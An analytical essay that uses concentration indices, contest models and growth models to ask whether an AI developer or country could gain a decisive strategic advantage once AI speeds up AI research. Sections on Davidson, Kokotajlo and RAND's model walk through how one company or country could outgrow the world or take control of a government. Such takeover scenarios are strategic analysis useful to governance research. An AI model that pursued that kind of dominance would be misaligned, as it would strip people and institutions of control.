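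Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index rose steadily but did not speed up significantly, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

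| Source | Basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November 5 | Benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, and redacted evidence | Progress about twice as fast |
| Anthropic, November 10 | Expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |
| Google DeepMind, October | Internal capability index and human involvement in code changes | No significant speed-up |
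| Kavukcuoglu, November 29 | Personal judgement | AI a major factor in recent gains |

It would be hasty to conclude that Anthropic had passed a threshold that Google DeepMind hadn't reached, as in the first row of the earlier table, although the evidence up to early November suggests this at face value. The two companies use different indices and baselines, and only Anthropic has let METR examine the question from inside. AI could even have contributed a lot to progress at Google DeepMind while the company's index held steady, if progress from other sources was slowing down.

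The ECI also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic alone doubled its pace for a year. If it had, it should have gained about 14 points on its rivals, yet in November OpenAI's best public model tied Anthropic's. Anthropic may have started well behind, OpenAI may have accelerated too, or Anthropic may have had much better models that it hadn't released.

### Unreleased models

The last possibility is hard to rule out, because revenue, user and token indices count only models that outsiders can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that even capability scores don't clearly show acceleration at Anthropic if they cover only public models. Those scores also fit a single jump, when the company introduced its more powerful Mythos class, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.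 dprkay, who redrew METR's graph in several ways, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

Outside testers can't fully measure what developers' models can do. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that independent evaluators could test Fable 5 but not Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Because of Fable 5's safety restrictions, about 8 percent of its tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests were routed to an older model, so its score partly measured that model.

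If a developer improves its models by 29 points a year and holds the best one back for four months, its internal model will be almost 10 points better than anything it sells, while its public score may only tie with a rival's. The compute index counts the chips that run the hidden model but doesn't show what they are running. The real gap may often be small. Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph differ by less than two points from public models of the same date, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress.

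### Counting models above a compute threshold

Governments can't easily observe what a model can do, so some laws use the amount of computation used to train it as a proxy. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds.

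The simulation started with the total compute in use for AI, assumed to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and allotted 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent after that. It then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The simulation was run 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

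| Models | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, cumulative | 23 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, cumulative | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷, cumulative | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 31 | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures are medians at the end of each year, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. One or two models exceed an absolute threshold at first, but many do within a few years. If the threshold is instead set relative to the largest training run, the number of models above it stays about the same, because the threshold rises as the largest run grows.

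The same distinction applies to takeoff. If a dangerous ability appears at a fixed level of capability, the first developer to pass that level is alone there only temporarily, and one can ask for how long. If the ability depends on being far ahead of everyone else, growth across the industry doesn't narrow the gap unless the followers grow faster than the leader. A tenfold lead is also a wide margin, equal to about twenty months of growth at 4.1-fold a year.

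Kumar and Manning also had to assume what share of the year's training compute the largest run uses, which they treat as a measure of concentration. If the largest run takes 50 percent, at most two developers can train at that scale, while at 5 percent up to twenty can. In their data, the share fell from 46 percent in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, to 15 percent in 2022 and about 10 percent in 2024. They expected more developers to reach the largest scale, so they weighted their forecast toward the lower end of a range from 5 to 50 percent.

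The share is a CR1 for training runs, and it reflects the frontier more closely than any chip total. But it can change even when developers' capabilities do not. For example, a developer lowers the share by splitting its budget between two medium-sized runs, even if it could have combined them into one large run. The calculation also covers only models that developers release and Epoch AI lists as notable.

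The forecast was close at first. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, and Epoch AI counted 24. By mid-April 2025 the count was 30, with six added in the previous two months. At that pace it would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast range of 32 to 64. Later counts are much less reliable because closed developers now disclose so little about training.

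The expectation that more developers would reach the frontier has been only partly met. Kumar and Manning named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. SpaceX has since bought xAI, and Mistral remains small by revenue, but Moonshot has come within about three months of the best public models. Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI associates the recent acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Part of their advantage comes from extra computation when they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

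### Whether compute shares predict who crosses first

A defender of the indices could accept all this and reply that developers reach thresholds by running experiments, which take compute. In the square-root model that Cotra uses, compute counts for as much as labour. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so it would have needed about one and a half times OpenAI's effective research labour to keep up.

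The argument may become stronger after a threshold. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that METR's findings refute the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, on which extra research labour achieves little without extra chips. But he finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow progress later. Developers past the threshold would all have plenty of AI researchers, so if compute did run short, their shares of it would largely determine their relative speeds.

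The evidence so far doesn't show a close link between how much compute a company has and how soon it reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic ranked third in compute at the end of 2025, but it was the company that declared the threshold met. This evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI may have passed a similar point without announcing it, and Anthropic's spending on compute had nearly caught up with OpenAI's by the third quarter of 2026. Companies seem to need a lot of compute to reach the threshold, but among those that have enough, the amount seems to be a poor guide to which gets there first.

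Short leads also make it less important who crosses a threshold first. Suppose the leader crosses four months before the follower and its pace doubles. By the time the follower crosses, the leader has made eight months of progress at its old pace, and the gap has grown from about 5 points to 9. But the follower's pace now doubles too, so it can reach the leader's present position in four months, and the lead measured in months is the same as it was before the threshold.

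The lead stays at four months under any speed-up, as long as the follower goes through the same speed-up four months later. With a tenfold speed-up, however, the capability gap would be about 47 points, more than three years of progress at the old pace. A short lead is therefore reassuring only if nothing decisive can happen within it. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration leads to the next, reaches superintelligence within a year, and a four-month lead would be a third of that time.

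## The value of being first

A developer that crosses a threshold four months early keeps an advantage only if it gains something that the others can't get later. That could happen if the developers are competing for a prize that only one of them can have. It could also happen if larger developers grow faster than smaller ones, so that an early lead feeds on itself. Either way, a developer with less than a third of the industry's resources could end up with most of what matters. (The calculations in this section are the author's own unless the text names a source.)

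### Contests for a single prize

In a market, a developer with 30 percent of the chips might hope for about 30 percent of the customers. In a contest, one developer takes the whole prize, and the chips only affect how likely each developer is to win. The usual formula comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study spending on political favours. It raises each contestant's input, x, to a power, r, and divides the result by the total for everyone:

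chance of winning = xʳ ÷ (sum of xʳ over all contestants)

*Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) treats the power r as a measure of noise. When r is close to zero, the outcome is nearly a lottery. As r grows without limit, the contestant with the largest input becomes certain to win. The table applies the formula to the five developers from the first section, whose compute shares are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

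| r | Leader's chance | Smallest developer's chance | HHI of winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 2,250 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.4% | 2,810 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.3% | 4,790 |
| 10 | 85% | under 0.01% | 7,370 |

The HHI of compute is 2,250 in every row. When r is 5, the leader's 20 percent advantage over the runner-up gives it odds of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 to 1.

Tullock's formula needs only shares, because doubling everyone's input leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) also describes a version in which the chances depend on the difference between inputs. Suppose a lead of 30 units to 25 gives odds of 1.2 to 1 in this version. If every developer doubles its chips, the lead becomes 60 to 50 and the odds rise to 1.44 to 1, but shares stay the same, so an index of shares would not show the change.

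There is little evidence for choosing a value of r for AI. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, an r of 5 would have given OpenAI a 54 percent chance of winning, Google DeepMind 34 percent and Anthropic 8 percent. Yet Anthropic was the company that later declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met, which is weak evidence against an r that high. A high r would also make the results depend heavily on whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranks higher, which the data can't settle.

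A steep contest also discourages developers that are behind. Suppose one developer can add 10 units of compute to the original 100. With r at 1, the smallest developer would gain 8 percentage points by adding them, and the leader would gain 6. With r at 5, the smallest would gain under 8 points and the leader 24. If both pay the same price for chips, the leader then has far more reason to buy them.

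### Patent races and level competitors

Economists have studied similar problems in patent races, where firms compete to be first with an invention. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) review this literature in *Racing to Ruin*. In the earliest models, from 1979 and 1980, each firm chose its investment once. In later models, firms can watch each other's progress and respond, and those that fall behind sometimes give up and sometimes leapfrog the leader. Corchón credits Baye and Hoppe's *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (2003) with deriving Tullock-type formulas for such races.

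*Publish or Perish*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, objects that race models assume the loser drops out. A firm that is falling behind can instead publish its findings, which may prevent its competitor from getting a patent at all. Releasing open weights is perhaps the closest equivalent for a trailing AI developer, since it makes the leader's capability less exclusive.

A larger weakness of the comparison with patents is that no equivalent law stops a second AI developer from using a capability it has reached by itself. A patent lets the winner legally exclude the runner-up, even if the runner-up made the same invention independently a week later. For AI to be a contest in Tullock's sense, the winner would have to exclude its rivals itself, for example by using the capability to gain a decisive strategic advantage before they reach it too.

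If there is such a prize, equal shares do not indicate safety. Corchón shows that, under standard assumptions, a contest between identical contestants has only one equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own investment), and in it everyone invests the same amount. With r at 1, five contestants each spend 16 percent of the prize's value, or 80 percent in total, while two contestants would spend 50 percent in total. Five identical developers racing for a single prize would therefore have an input HHI of 2,000, the lowest possible for five, until one of them won everything.

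Close competition may also make the race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in "Racing to the Precipice", and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is c − s. The developer with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing.

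Suppose the runner-up takes no safety precautions. A leader that is 0.1 ahead in capability can then choose a safety level of just under 0.1 and still win, which leaves about a 90 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.7 ahead could cut the chance to about 30 percent. In this model, a large lead allows the leader to be careful but doesn't force it to be.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of a catastrophe, however large, may not restrain developers if the winner gains enough over the runner-up. Holding back doesn't protect a developer from a disaster that its rival causes. By contrast, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, neither pushes the technology past a definite limit if each immediately sees the other stop. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

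### Growth that favours the largest

A developer can also become dominant through growth, without a prize, if larger developers grow at faster rates. Growth at equal rates doesn't change concentration. If all five developers double in size every year, their shares after a decade are still 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, and the HHI is still 2,250.

Tom Davidson uses an equation with this property in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

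Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an actor's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The actor's proportional growth rate is k times its current size, so an actor twice as large has twice the growth rate. This is called hyperbolic growth. When t reaches 1 ÷ (kY₀), the denominator is zero and the size becomes infinite, which is called a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth until some physical limit slows it.

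| Time elapsed, as a share of the leader's time to singularity | Leader's size compared with its start | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30% | 2,250 |
| 50% | 2 | 36% | 2,530 |
| 75% | 4 | 45% | 3,040 |
| 90% | 10 | 61% | 4,280 |
| 99% | 100 | 92% | 8,560 |

Halfway to the leader's singularity, the index has risen by only about 280 points. That is less than the 375-point rise in the first section, when the smallest developer left the market, so an observer would have no particular reason for alarm. If the singularity is ten years away, the index doubles from 4,280 to 8,560 in less than eleven months near the end, so it shows the leader's dominance only as it happens.

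All five developers follow the same curve with different delays, so the runner-up never falls further behind in time. In the ten-year case, it stays two years behind the leader. The shares diverge because two years of growth makes an increasingly large proportional difference.

This is an extreme case for AI developers, because the equation makes each one's growth depend only on its own size, but real developers buy chips with investors' money and learn from each other's published work. Davidson applied the equation to countries, and most of his essay is about how far similar complications would weaken the result.

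### Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world

The argument starts with the possibility that advanced AI could make economic growth keep accelerating. An economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra human workers, but it could turn it into more AI and robots. If these could do all human work, more output would add labour, which would produce more output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. If it did, the largest economy would grow fastest and could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. Its government would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone.

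Trade is the first complication. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, more than any other country. But if the other countries trade freely with one another, they act like a single economy with 75 percent, and this bloc grows fastest. Under Davidson's equation, the American share would be under 5 percent by the time the bloc was 90 percent of the way to its singularity. A country therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow everyone else.

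Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The American share can't rise eightfold because it is already 25 percent. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold instead, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

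No country is self-sufficient, though. Advanced chips need machines and materials from many places, and a leader that stopped trading would have to recreate ASML's lithography, among much else. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would recover its old output in about nineteen months if its economy doubled every year, and in eleven days if it doubled every week. A leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that kept it on course.

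Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of techniques from the leader to others, much more seriously. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting what others had invented. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson adds that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model, which included a graph of performance against computation, by itself made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model that a developer sells, and they can take apart a robot or a chip.

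The location of the world's factories makes containment harder still. An American company with superintelligent AI would have plenty of cognitive work to sell but would need machines, materials and workers, most of which are abroad. In Davidson's example, AI systems teach workers in Germany to make robots with German machines, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany too. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version of that effort is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

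Such a group might also hesitate because, if 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He also considers resources that nobody owns yet, especially those in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. But it would no longer need to stay ahead in technology to keep that share, because its claim on the solar system could last after other countries eventually caught up with its inventions.

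### One company against everyone else

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same, and calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, then use its temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI compute. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

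That still wouldn't give it most of the world's output, which also takes buildings, machines and vehicles. The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital can build copies of itself and double every month, it will have $512 trillion by then, more than the rest of the world has.

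Davidson first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrives. At that rate the company would need almost nine years instead of nine months. He later added that the AI systems available just after an explosion in software progress would be a better guide, which makes faster doubling more plausible. A government would also have to let a private company build an industrial base larger than its own country's. But a company can withhold sales that would help competitors more easily than a country can, because its managers can refuse them, while a government has to restrain many firms that want to make them.

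### A lead measured in months

Davidson's company needs its lead to last while it builds factories. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of months or a few years could be decisive in itself, even if the leader never progressed faster than the rest of the world combined. He accepted for the sake of argument a forecast by Christiano that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned roughly as follows:

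1. Several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. He suggests that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance against the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it fit into a period of 0.3 to 3 years. A lead of that length should then be enough.
3. A project can build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while it uses everybody else's published ones.
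4. Secrets need not leak 10 to 100 times faster just because research speeds up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors and parent companies also support AI labs through years of losses, so the leader would not have to sell its secrets.

Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over at 30 percent or more, given a takeoff of this kind. But his illustration is weaker than he made it look. He supposes that the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster. A four-month lead, like the one the capability scores briefly suggested in November 2026, would require progress to be 90 times faster.

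Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. A follower that is 300 ideas behind and gains 100 a year is three years behind. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea gap is a lead of less than four months.

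Whether the leader can compensate depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind, just as the runner-up remains two years behind in the hyperbolic example.

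Suppose that the leader makes only 10 percent of its progress with its own discoveries and the other 90 percent with public ones. Most of what speeds up the leader then speeds up the follower equally. In the example, the leader would find 100 of its 1,000 new ideas a year itself. Even if the follower found none, the gap would widen by only 100 ideas a year, and the leader would need more than twenty years to restore its original three-year lead.

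This correction makes a project's share of research matter again. In the original argument, a project with a small share of the world's research could become dominant by hoarding its results. In the corrected argument, a project must produce a large share of the relevant progress itself, or its lead will shrink as the world's progress speeds up. Kokotajlo suggests that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research, done within one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, would probably be enough.

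OpenAI had 28 percent of the compute that the five American developers used at the end of 2025, just short of that line, but only 11 percent of the world's installed AI compute, far below it. The five-developer figure seems closer to what Kokotajlo means, but it leaves out Chinese laboratories, universities and chip designers, whose discoveries a leader would also use. And a developer that publishes its research builds up no lead in ideas, however large its share of compute.

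In his review, Kokotajlo still sees some potential for decisive advantages. He thinks a short lead would be powerful in a fast-moving world, if a project could keep one. He also imagines a company gaining control of its government through lobbying and technology instead of by fighting it, which could require far less than half of the world's resources.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, built a model to work out when an economic lead shrinks and when it grows. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc and tracks three gaps between them. Technology is how good each bloc's AI is, deployment is how widely its economy uses the AI, and hardware is the capacity to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. After the head start fades, the gaps change according to these rules:

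- Technology gap: changes by a × (technology gap) + b × (deployment gap)
- Deployment gap: changes by c × (technology gap) + d × (deployment gap), minus a penalty if deployment outruns hardware
- Hardware gap: changes by m × (income gap) + h × (hardware gap)

The letters here replace Sytsma's Greek ones, and the gaps are differences between logarithms. If a is negative, the follower catches up by copying. A value of −0.14, for example, halves the technology gap every five years if nothing else affects it. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The b term represents learning from use, and the c term represents the wider use that better technology makes possible.

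A lead can grow even when a and d are both negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when b × c is greater than a × d, because learning and wider use then reinforce each other faster than copying and saturation reduce the lead. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04. The lead then fades if b and c are both 0.1, since b × c is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, since b × c is 0.09.

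Scarce hardware limits how far the leader can deploy its AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up. The leader can use its extra income to buy more hardware, use the hardware to deploy more AI and learn from the results. Sytsma calls this a moat. It resembles the loop discussed in earlier sections, in which companies spend revenue on compute and use the compute to build better models.

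Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. "Fast" and "slow" describe how quickly investment responds to better productivity.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
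| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In 20 to 24 percent of the runs, the blocs were on course to converge. In the rest, the lead was growing but stayed below 100-fold, usually far below, and after twenty years the leader's income averaged only about 30 percent above the follower's.

The share of runs in the table that end in dominance depends on the range Sytsma chose for a, so it should not be read as the probability of dominance. Sytsma drew a uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into more than 60 percent of the runs. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with an explosion reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of the runs without one. The model shows what follows if the leader's AI progress feeds on itself,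 but it does not show whether that will happen.

The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on diffusion. Sytsma set it by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. If only a twentieth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and uniform draws from the new range would produce an explosion in about 26 percent of runs.

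Sytsma also uses the model to test how much a follower can do once the gap has reached five to one. A strong policy of denial, which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and infrastructure, prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 percent of those with one. Acting earlier worked better, especially against an explosion. An index of the two blocs' incomes would give poor early warning, because it starts at 5,000 when the blocs are equal and is still only about 5,560 when the leader has twice the follower's income. At five to one, it is about 7,220. Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback itself, such as how fast deployment grows and how much income goes into hardware.

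The model leaves out alliances, political reactions and any loss of control over the AI. It also keeps the rate of copying constant however far ahead the leader gets. Sytsma notes that if followers copied at a higher rate as the gap grew, the gap would tend to become very large but eventually stop widening.

### How quickly leads erode

The record so far suggests that early leads erode. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Among AI developers, OpenAI has lost its large lead in revenue, and open-weight models trail the best public models by some months.

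But this record comes from a time when discovery and copying both happened at human speed. Suppose rivals now need four months to copy an advance. If discovery and copying both become ten times faster, rivals will need twelve days, and the gap in capability will be no larger than it is today. If only discovery speeds up that much, the gap will be ten times as large. AI could help a rival analyse stolen code or reproduce a published result, but it would do less to speed up recruiting an insider or building a data centre.

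One commenter on Kokotajlo's review similarly argued that leaks and spying depend on social processes, which may not accelerate as much as technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He said only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

The leader's need for money works in the other direction. Selling access to its best model lets competitors learn from the outputs, but withholding the model gives up revenue that would have bought chips, and a competitor that does sell may overtake it. The pressure to sell seems strong in a takeoff of several years, because the economy would be growing quickly and the leader's existing funds would buy a shrinking share of the world's compute. The pressure is much weaker over a few months. Anthropic's cash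 alone would cover more than a year of its commitments, so a company in its position could keep a model to itself for that long if its investors allowed it.

How much the leader gives away also depends on how many competitors it has. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their services abroad, which would spread the technology and let foreign manufacturers keep much of the gain. A single company could charge monopoly prices, choose its customers, and instruct its AI systems not to help anyone copy its technology. On this view, a low HHI among frontier developers contributes to diffusion, and the same lead would erode more slowly in an industry with one seller than in one with five.

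## What an index value says about the largest actor

In Davidson's argument, an actor can outgrow everyone else combined only if it starts with more than half of the total. Some sources publish an HHI without the shares behind it, so it helps to know what an index value implies about the largest share. (The calculations in this section are again the author's own unless the text names a source.)

### Limits on the leader's share

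Write the HHI as a fraction, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the largest share s.

1. The leader's square, s², is one of the squares that add up to H. So s² can't be larger than H, and s can't be larger than the square root of H.
2. Each square is a share multiplied by itself. If we multiply every share by s instead, the total can only grow or stay the same. All the shares add up to 1, so the new total is s, and H can't be larger than s.

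The largest share therefore lies between H and √H. For an HHI of 2,500 (H = 0.25), that means between 25 and 50 percent. Four equal actors produce this value, and one actor with half the market and many tiny competitors produces almost the same value. No actor has a majority if the HHI is below 2,500, and one must have a majority if it is above 5,000. Between those values, the index alone doesn't determine whether any actor has a majority.

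The largest actor's share lies between H and √H, and this range is widest at an HHI of exactly 2,500. American agencies used that value as the threshold for high concentration from 2010 to 2023.

Geneticists use the same sum to measure how uniform a population's genes are. *Bounding measures of genetic similarity and diversity using majorization* (Aw and Rosenberg, 2018) proves a sharper lower limit on the largest actor's share, s. For a given s, the index is highest when as many actors as possible have that share and one more has the remainder. At an HHI of 4,000, this raises the lower limit from 40 to 44 percent. The political scientist Rein Taagepera had already published equivalent limits in 2007, as *The effective number of parties given the share of the largest component* (CJH, 2025) points out.

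Taagepera's version also uses the number of actors, which can considerably narrow the range of possible shares for the largest one. The compute index of 2,220 alone is consistent with a leader holding anywhere from 23 to 47 percent. Knowing that the index covers five developers lowers the upper limit to 33 percent, and the leader, OpenAI, had 28 percent.

| Quantity | HHI | Possible share of the leader | Actual share |
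|---|---|---|---|
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149–1,660 | 11–41% | 19% |
| Compute of five developers, December 2025 | 2,220 | 22–47% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Chatbot visits, May 2026 | 3,630 | 36–60% | 53% (ChatGPT) |
| Frontier-model releases by country, 2025 | about 4,100 | 41–64% | 48% (China) |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | 4,174 | 42–65% | about 57% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | 5,280 | 53–73% | 62% (Anthropic) |

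The largest actor can have a majority at one index value and lack one at a higher value. ChatGPT had a majority of visits at an index of 3,630, while China did not have a majority of releases at about 4,100.

The OpenRouter row needs two index values because Akimitsu leaves the residual unsquared. The lower value gives a reliable minimum for the leader's share, but only the higher value gives a reliable maximum.

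Anthropic's 62 percent is its share of the combined revenue of only two companies, itself and OpenAI. Adding China's six leading AI firms, which according to Epoch AI earn about 10 percent as much as those two combined, would lower it to 56 percent. Anthropic's share of the whole industry was only about 37 percent in August.

### Voting power

The HHI changes smoothly as the leader's share passes 50 percent, but a party that passes 50 percent of the seats in a parliament can outvote all the others combined. Caulier and Dumont (2005), in *The effective number of relevant parties*, object that the effective number of parties still indicates several relevant parties in that case. They replace each party's share of seats with its voting power.

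The normalised Banzhaf index measures an actor's power by counting its "swings", which are the majority coalitions that would lose their majority without it. The actor's score is its number of swings divided by the total for all actors.

If three actors have shares of 49, 26 and 25 percent, any two of them form a majority, so each is a swing in both of its two-member coalitions. No actor is a swing in the coalition of all three, because the other two would still have a majority without it. Each actor therefore has two of the six swings, or a third of the power. If the shares are 51, 25 and 24 percent, the largest actor is the only swing in every winning coalition, so it has all the power.

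| Shares | HHI | Effective number from shares | Power | Effective number from power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 26, 25 | 3,702 | 2.70 | a third each | 3 |
| 51, 25, 24 | 3,802 | 2.63 | 100%, 0, 0 | 1 |

The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same results here, though it is calculated differently. An actor's value is the share of all possible orderings of the actors in which that actor's arrival creates a majority. Caulier and Dumont prefer the Banzhaf index because they want to measure influence over a decision, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index describes how the winners might expect to divide a prize.

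If votes were proportional to compute, OpenAI and DeepMind would each have had 29 percent of the voting power among the five AI developers at the end of 2025, and the other three would each have had 14 percent. SpaceXAI, with 10 percent of the compute, would have had as much power as Anthropic, with 19 percent, because SpaceXAI could replace Anthropic in any majority that needed Anthropic and the group would still have a majority.

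Taagepera's own remedy, which needs less data, is to report 1 divided by the largest share beside the effective number. A value below 2 means that the largest actor has a majority. In the example, the value falls from 2.04 to 1.96. *Conservation of Balance in the Size of Parties* (Taagepera, 2005) also proposes an index of balance, −log s ÷ log p, where s is the largest share and p is the number of parties. The index equals 1 when all shares are equal and about 0.75 for the first section's five developers, with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. But if a hundred tiny laboratories divided the last 10 percent among them, the index would fall to 0.26 without the leader gaining anything. The largest share by itself is a safer measure for AI because nobody knows how many small developers there are.

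### When resources work like votes

Some resources are votes, such as those at Anthropic, where the company that the founders organised has 50.1 percent. If the other votes were spread among many small holders, the HHI for all the votes would be only about 2,510, yet the founders' company would win every decision that takes a simple majority.

On Bitcoin, computing power works like votes, and anyone with more than half of it can outpace the other participants and rewrite recent transactions. On Ethereum, where votes depend on deposited coins, just over a third of them is enough to stop the network from finalising transactions. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) treats the HHI as better suited to services that a few actors provide than to ownership or control of an asset.

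The growth of whole economies could also resemble a vote, if Davidson is right about the need for a majority, but holding a share of the chips in data centres mostly doesn't. A developer with 51 percent of the world's AI compute can't forbid the others to train models, and it gains no sudden ability it lacked at 49 percent. A developer might also win a race for a decisive capability with 30 percent, particularly if its rivals don't pool their resources.

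The Banzhaf index also assumes that every coalition is equally likely and that every actor is united. Caulier and Dumont give the example of a parliament whose parties hold 41, 10, 39 and 10 percent of the seats. If the others refuse to govern with the last party, no majority is possible without the first, even though it holds well under half the seats. An alliance between American and Chinese developers may be about as unlikely. A bloc with 41 percent could then be indispensable to any plan that required a majority, and neither the HHI nor an ordinary Banzhaf index would show this.

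### Raising shares to higher powers

The HHI squares each share, but nothing requires the power to be 2. The economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed a family of indices in which the analyst chooses the power, a. The calculation is:

effective number = (sum of sᵃ over all actors)^(1 ÷ (1 − a))

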